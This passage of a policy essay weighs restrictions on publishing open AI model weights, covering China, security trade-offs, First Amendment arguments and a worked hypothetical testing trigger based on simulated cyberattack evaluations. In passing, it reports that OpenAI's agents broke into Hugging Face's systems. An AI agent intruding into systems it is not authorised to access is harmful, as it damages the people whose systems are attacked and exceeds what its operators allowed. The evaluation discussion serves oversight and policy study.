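An American restriction might simply move users to foreign models. Just Security argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China and would spread Chinese models around the world. Low prices already attract American companies to Chinese models, since hosted American models cost up to 30 times as much, according to the congressional report that Uren discusses. MacCarthy replies that the United States could make testing a condition of selling any model there, foreign or domestic. That would influence a Chinese company that wants American customers, but it would not stop the company from publishing its weights at home.

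China may itself restrict some open-weight releases. *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026) describes draft rules that would require approval to export certain advanced models. The consultation closed on 15 November 2026. If the final rules cover published weights, they might slow foreign releases more than any American law would, though China could also use them to favour its own companies.

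Openness has security benefits as well as commercial ones. Dille's (2026) *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* reports that the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, stressed lower costs when it asked lawmakers to preserve access. Defenders also use the same models as attackers. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used the open model GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems. Hugging Face's chief executive says that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. Henry Papadatos, who opposes publishing dangerous capabilities, calls this overstated because a hospital can't change its methods in a week, as a criminal gang can. Both points seem right, so it may make sense to give defenders access to a powerful model before its weights become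 public.

The legal objection to restricting open weights is that publishing them may be speech under the First Amendment. In the 1990s the State Department refused to let Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student, share an encryption program and a paper about it. A federal district court held that both were protected speech, as Lawfare recounts. Bernstein's program was source code, which people can read, while weights are long lists of numbers that express nothing to a human reader. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* argues that a law could restrict weights for what they do. Another Lawfare article disagrees, arguing that language models are made from expression and have a claim to the strongest protection.

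Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers the question open but recommends building the protections into any licensing system regardless. When governments license speech, courts have generally required clear standards, a quick decision and prompt access to a judge, with the burden of proof on the government. Those requirements would also have prevented some failures in the older fields, such as the 38-month pause on gain-of-function research.

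### One trigger worked through

By early December 2026 the US government had set up a voluntary review of advanced models for up to 30 days before release, according to Tom's Hardware. It had also signed a voluntary accord in which six companies promised internal controls and outside audits (Arnold & Porter, *What's In A Name?*, 2026). *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the review framework exempts open models. Neither measure restricts the publication of weights.

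The following trigger is therefore invented, and it concerns models that could carry out a whole cyberattack with little human help. Developers may publish weights freely until a closed model crosses that threshold. After that, anyone who wants to publish the weights of a model with similar general ability must first submit it for testing.

| Part | Choice | Precedent | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
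| Indicator | Share of runs in which a model, without safeguards, completes a long simulated attack | EPA's validated hormone tests | A score in a simulation misjudges the real danger |
| Threshold | 20 successes in 40 runs, published in advance | The Basel guide | Officials treat a lower score as proof of safety |
| Who measures | CAISI, while the Commerce Department decides | Separate crash investigators in aviation | Too few staff, as in EPA's screening programme |
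| Default while undecided | No publication, but hosted access continues | "No data, no market" under REACH | Slow testing holds up harmless models |
| First reversible step | A 30-day hold on that model's weights | The J&J vaccine pause | Somebody leaks the weights |
| Standard of proof | The test result for a hold; substantial evidence, including on milder measures, for a ban | The 1991 asbestos ruling | The evidence on milder measures isn't ready |
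| Deadline | 14 days to test; the hold lapses unless officials renew it in writing, with a limit of 90 days | The old US review of new chemicals | Officials let it lapse, or renew it without thinking |
| Exit condition | A retest below the threshold, an equally capable open model already public, or the 90-day limit | CDC's laboratory-by-laboratory reviews | Developers race to publish first |

The indicator could build on a test that AISI already runs, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network of about 20 machines. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, so success doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected company. Partial scores are also hard to interpret. GLM-5.2 kept pace with the closed model Opus 4.6 as far as step 11 and then stalled, and AISI could not tell whether it lacked hacking skill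 or the ability to sustain a long task. A model that overcame one such obstacle might suddenly finish the attack, so rising partial scores may give little warning before a model succeeds.

Forty runs are enough to reduce the role of luck. With a threshold of five successes in ten runs, a model with a true success rate of 30 per cent would reach it about 15 per cent of the time, and one with a true rate of 70 per cent would miss it about 5 per cent of the time. With a threshold of 20 successes in 40 runs, both error rates fall below 1 per cent, though a model whose true rate is close to 50 per cent could still fall on either side. AISI puts the cost of a run with Opus 4.6 at about $85, so 40 runs would cost about $3,400, a small sum for a government.

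A threshold based on computing power would be easier to check but would not measure what a model can do. China's draft rules include a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations. Epoch AI roughly estimates that the closed model Grok 4 used five times that amount and Kimi K2.5 about a seventeenth of it, yet Kimi K2.5 scored slightly higher, at 148.2 against 147.4. The draft also mentions models that rank in the world's top ten. A ranking would not go out of date, but it would always cover ten models, however safe they were.

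A public threshold would differ from the one in the June 2026 order, which the National Security Agency sets and which is classified. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warns that the order sets no response times and gives developers little ability to challenge a decision. A drawback of a public threshold is that a developer could aim to score just below it. CAISI could publish the required success rate and keep the details of the test network secret.

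Suppose a closed model crosses the threshold on 1 March. If open models lag by four to seven months, officials should expect one to match it between July and the end of September. Officials tell software companies and hospitals to prepare, and start collecting the evidence a court would want, such as how many attacks faster security updates would prevent. On 20 June an American developer submits a model. CAISI reports on 4 July that the model succeeded in 26 of 40 runs, and the Commerce Department imposes a hold that can last until 2 October. In the meantime, defenders use the hosted version to find and repair weaknesses in their own systems.

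On 1 August, a Chinese developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. This meets the exit condition, so the hold on the American model ends, since keeping it would only handicap the company that had cooperated. The government can still ask American hosts to remove the Chinese model, but the five months of preparation since March now help it most.
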